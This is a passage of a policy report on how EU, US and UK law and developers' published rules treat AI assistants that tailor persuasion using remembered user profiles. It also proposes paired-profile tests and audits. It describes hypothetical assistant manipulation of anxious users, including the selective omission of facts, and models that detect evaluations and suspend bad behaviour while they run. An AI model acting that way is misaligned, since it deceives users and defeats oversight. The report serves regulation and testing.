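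The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, politics, religion and a few other subjects. A company may use such data only if an exception applies. For an assistant, the most realistic one is the user's explicit consent. Another exception allows uses that protect a person's vital interests, but it covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent, so it wouldn't apply to someone typing a question about a sore knee.

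A record that a user takes warfarin is health data, so the company would need explicit consent to remember it for case A. A memory setting that is on by default probably isn't enough. Claude's opt-in for health information fits the rule better.

Case C is harder to justify under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal something sensitive can get the extra protection too. If "this user seems anxious" suggests something about the user's mental health, the company would need explicit consent to use it. An honest request would read something like "May we use signs of anxiety in your messages to choose what will persuade you?", and few people would agree. The GDPR may therefore prevent case C where the AI Act doesn't. But a company could argue that a passing mood is not health data, and the GDPR is unclear on this point.

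The AI Act requires companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analyzing them, but it defines such systems by their use of biometric data, which means measurements of the body or behavior. A company would therefore have to tell users if its assistant inferred anxiety from a trembling voice, but not if it inferred anxiety from the words of a typed message, even if the assistant wrote the same frightening reply in both cases.

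### Political advertising and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's political advertising rules, which have applied since October 2025, are stricter about profiling than the AI Act. According to the European Commission's summary, they ban profiling based on sensitive data in online political advertising. Other targeting must use data collected from the person, with their explicit consent, and nobody may target people who are at least a year under the voting age.

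In the election case, if a political party ran or paid for the assistant, it would probably be illegal to use people's political views to decide who reads "the official belongs to your party." The regulation would generally not cover an ordinary assistant that wrote the same words without a political client, because its answer would not be political advertising.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act may fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal on November 11, 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would apply to every business with an online interface, and its wording has no threshold of significant harm. Case C might therefore violate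 it even if the vaccine benefited the user. But it is unclear whether a chatbot's words are part of an interface, as a misleading button is.

The proposal's rules on profiling are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive data or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* had described an initiative to address unfair personalization, especially where it exploits people's vulnerabilities. In its impact assessment, the Commission also favored a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 doesn't contain one.

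Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, credits the proposal with new bans on manipulative design but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it can protect people well from AI agents and personalized prices. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so the text may change. If they adopt it unchanged, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

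### The United States and the United Kingdom

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires specific notices. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law doesn't name products such as ChatGPT, but an assistant with memory is more likely to fit that description. Customer service bots and some other products are exempt.

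If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must say clearly that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

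These warnings are for a whole group and are triggered by age or an expression of suicidal thoughts. The law neither requires nor forbids the operator to find the wording that works best on a particular teenager. It also doesn't require warnings about drug interactions, so it doesn't apply to case A.

Under federal consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A message to anxious users that implied a rare complication was common could be deceptive even if every sentence in it were true.

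The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it has to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under its long-standing policy, emotional distress alone does not usually count as a substantial injury. Case C would probably not count as unfair, for much the same reason that it escapes the EU's ban. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits how far American lawmakers can dictate the content of a correction.

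The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concludes in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that language models create no new data protection duties for advertisers but change how companies have to apply the existing ones. A chatbot can combine a user's prompts with other signals to infer something the user never disclosed and wouldn't expect the system to work out. Companies need to know which inferences influence the choice of an ad and whether any are sensitive. Users should be able to recognize an ad and understand how their prompts, past conversations or inferred interests affected it.

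A painkiller advertisement beside the answer in case A would raise all these issues. The warfarin warning itself is not advertising, but the UK's version of the GDPR still applies to the record of the medicine. It also applies to an inferred mood used in an ordinary correction, which is not advertising either. The ICO's promised code of practice on AI may eventually include more guidance on such corrections.

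The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of Parliament, calls the UK's law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, and responsibility placed on whoever is best able to prevent harm. For tailored messages, that is usually the developer, who decides what the model remembers and what it is trained to aim for.

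### What the developers promise

Developers' published rules say more than the law about how an assistant should influence people, but companies can change these rules at will.

OpenAI introduced the current version of its rules on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules are built on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules about style, and style should now depend more on users' preferences.

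The October 2025 version was more explicit about the limits of personalization. OpenAI ranked its rules by how easily others could override them. Hints in a user's history could override "guidelines", the weakest kind, but in products such as ChatGPT personalization was never to override any stronger rule. OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted manipulation, and to give ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encouraged but did not require outside companies building on its models to provide such access. A pharmacy's chatbot could therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT without the same promise about warnings.

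In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Tailoring can raise such cases, because supporting human agency clearly rules out deceiving an anxious user but doesn't settle whether a model may choose a true and frightening story because of what it remembers about the user.

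Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more specific about methods. It allows evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and it rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable explaining how it is trying to influence someone, or would expect them to be upset to find out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. Case C fails on each of these points. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' interests. Even under such restrictions, Claude should still give basic safety information when a life is at risk. The constitution leaves a lot to judgment, including how relevant a remembered fact has to be before Claude may base an emotional appeal on it.

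Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm on a large scale. This threshold concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, and a single frightening message would fall far below it. The framework does not set rules for what Gemini may write to one user, nor does it address memory or users' right to reach their own conclusions.

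Anthropic's wording therefore answers case C most clearly, OpenAI's covers memory most fully, and Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to measuring persuasive power. None of them sets a numerical standard, such as the largest acceptable difference between the facts two users receive.

Published rules also describe what developers intend. As KIberblick points out, OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI introduced in March 2026 to measure how well they do. The tests are useful, but OpenAI wrote them as well as the rules, and it built the models, so outsiders need their own way to check.

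### How a paired-profile test works

Anyone who can add to an assistant's memory can compare its answers under different user profiles without recruiting volunteers. A careful paired-profile test has six steps.

1. **Fix everything except the profile.** The tester chooses one question, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take for a sore knee?", and keeps the model version, settings and country the same. Each answer comes from a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it.

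2. **Change one item.** One profile includes warfarin and the other doesn't. The second should contain a harmless item of similar length, such as a liking for jazz, because adding any text to a prompt can change the answer.

3. **Write down what should change.** Deciding this in advance keeps the tester from excusing whatever the assistant does. The table gives some examples.

| Item that differs | What should change | What should stay the same |
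|---|---|---|
| Takes warfarin (ibuprofen question) | A warning that names warfarin | Facts about ibuprofen that apply to everyone |
| Signs of anxiety (vaccine question) | At most, a calmer tone | Facts, risk figures and weaknesses of the trials |
| Political party (election claim) | Nothing | Facts, sources and certainty |
| Basic reading level (any warning) | Sentence length and vocabulary | Any exception that could change what the reader does |
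| Probably aged 15 (extreme diet) | Added advice to talk to a trusted adult | The refusal to write the plan and the main dangers |

4. **Repeat each question.** Assistants give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester also has to run one profile twice to see how much the answers vary by chance.

5. **Score the answers without seeing the profiles.** The scorers check which facts appear from a list drawn up beforehand, how certain the answer sounds, whether it contains a warning and where. They rate the tone separately, for instance by counting frightening scenes. A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a sample. Hiding the profiles keeps them from biasing the scores.

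6. **Compare the difference between profiles with ordinary variation.** Suppose an assistant mentions that a vaccine trial had a short follow-up in 80 of 100 answers to a calm user, and in 78 of 100 when the tester runs the calm profile again. If it does so in only 55 of 100 answers to an anxious user, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The assistant is hiding a weakness from the people it expects to worry about it.

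Testers should use several cues, as Weeber and colleagues advise. For example, they could give the assistant the same detail about a user in a saved memory, a plain statement and a realistic old chat. They also need many different questions, because a hundred answers about ibuprofen don't show how an assistant handles medicines in general.

Detecting a difference between profiles takes a manageable number of test answers. Suppose an assistant should give everybody a particular warning, but does so 95% of the time for one profile and 90% for another. About 435 answers per profile are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ruling out rare failures takes more test answers. If an assistant gives the warfarin warning in all 300 test answers, it could still be omitting it in 1% of cases, which would leave 10,000 out of a million users on warfarin without a warning.

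An outsider can't see which profile items the software put in the prompt, so they can't tell whether a warning failed because the software didn't retrieve the relevant fact or because the model had the fact and used it poorly. The developer can tell by reading the prompt. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI system that learns to detect evaluations and suspends its bad behavior until they are over. A test is harder to recognize when its profiles are realistic, with the important item placed among ordinary chats about shopping and work.

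The test's main limitation is that it doesn't measure how messages influence users. For example, it can show that an assistant sends frightening stories to anxious users, but not whether the stories change anyone's mind.

### Measuring the persuasion itself

To measure influence, a regulator would need an experiment on people. Take the average gain of 0.43 points from a user profile and suppose that beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points. The regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the study's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

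n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 0.43² ≈ 53,000.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides the standard deviation by the gain because a change is harder to detect when beliefs vary widely or the gain is small.

Measuring beliefs beforehand greatly reduces the number of people an experiment needs. If people's earlier beliefs correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, the earlier ratings explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. With only 36% left unexplained, the required sample falls from 53,000 to about 19,000 per group, or 38,000 people in total. The same reasoning gives a standard error of about 0.19 points for 25,000 conversations split equally between two groups, close to the 0.20 in the largest comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues.

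Regulators can check an assistant's messages much more easily than the effects of those messages on users. A paired-profile test with a few hundred answers takes hours. A regulator could afford one experiment with 38,000 people to measure effects, but it could hardly repeat the experiment for each assistant, subject and language every time a developer released a new model. By the time the regulator published the results, the model might no longer be in use.

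Larger effects on a known group are easier to detect. Suppose a profile adds 4.3 points for anxious users and nothing for anyone else. If researchers measured prior beliefs, they would need about 190 anxious people per group to detect this. If one person in ten is anxious, they would have to screen about 3,800 people to find enough. A regulator who suspects an effect on a particular group can therefore test for it. A paired-profile test is a good way to choose which users to study, because there is much less reason to recruit anxious users if their messages don't differ from anyone else's.

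Researchers would need to think carefully about the ethics of deliberately frightening anxious people. The AI Act exempts research on systems before they reach the market, so a laboratory may study manipulative messages with volunteers. The European Commission says this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tested such messages on its ordinary users would therefore have to obey Article 5.

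Article 5(1)(a) does not require experimental proof. Evidence of a manipulative aim can replace a measurement of distortion, and the distortion and harm need only be likely. A developer's internal records could be better evidence of that aim than any survey, for example if they showed that the developer had trained a model to change anxious users' beliefs as much as possible.

### Logs, visible profiles and opt-outs

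One proposal is to make developers log how their assistants use profiles. A useful log would include the model version, the profile items the software put in the prompt, and the answer. If a user complained about case C, an investigator could see whether "anxious" was among the items. The log would help less if the model had inferred the user's anxiety from the current conversation, because no stored item would record this.

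Regulators have begun asking about logging, though mostly for AI agents that act on people's behalf. The UK's ICO has called for evidence on agents' security, logging and legal responsibility by November 20, 2026, to inform an official code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its 30 questions to developers cover logs that reveal tampering and ways to keep information from one session out of another (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The same measures would suit assistants with memory, since an investigator can't rely on a log that the company could edit unnoticed.

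But a complete log is a second copy of the user's private information, with a record of how the assistant used it, and others may get hold of it. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. Rijo's *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (2026) reports on a study in which six of nine chatbots passed the titles of chats, or links to them, to outside tracking services. Even a title such as "Ibuprofen with warfarin" reveals a medicine. Rejecting cookies left about 81% of third-party services active.

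Auditors can estimate how often an assistant uses inferred moods in answers about health without keeping every conversation. A random sample of about 9,600 conversations gives an estimate accurate to within one percentage point, however many users the assistant has. The developer could remove names, delete the sample after the audit and keep no comparable log for anyone else. A sample of this size would probably miss an abuse that affects one conversation in 100,000. Users who suspect such an abuse could choose to save and submit their own conversations, but this depends on their noticing that something is wrong.

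Showing users their profiles would help with that and would let them correct mistakes, such as a father's medicine recorded as the user's own. The GDPR already gives people in the EU a right to see and correct data about them, which can include inferences. But anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could read the profile too. A controlling partner could learn about a pregnancy test or a plan to leave. Asking for a password before showing sensitive entries would reduce this risk, unless the partner knows the password.

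A list of entries also doesn't show how the assistant uses them. "Worries about health" looks harmless to a user who doesn't know that it makes the assistant choose frightening stories. A more informative display would name the entries that influenced a particular answer and offer the answer the assistant would have given without them. OpenAI's incomplete list of sources under some answers is a step toward this.

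Opt-outs need the least data of all, but with a single switch for memory, users who want to stop the assistant from exploiting their moods must also give up the warfarin warning. Separate switches would be better, one for medicines and allergies and another for inferred moods and personality. The second could be off by default. Defaults matter because most people never change them, which is also the strongest reason to take seriously Domínguez de Olazábal's complaint about leaving the work to users.

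Protecting vulnerable people can require more data, since a company can't treat minors or anxious users differently without identifying them. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposed Digital Fairness Act avoids this by stating that traders don't have to process additional data to identify minors or vulnerable people. This protects privacy but also lets a company avoid some duties by not checking who is a minor or vulnerable. A rule against choosing any user's messages based on inferred anxiety avoids the problem, because a company can follow it without knowing who is anxious, and a tester can use two invented profiles to check compliance.
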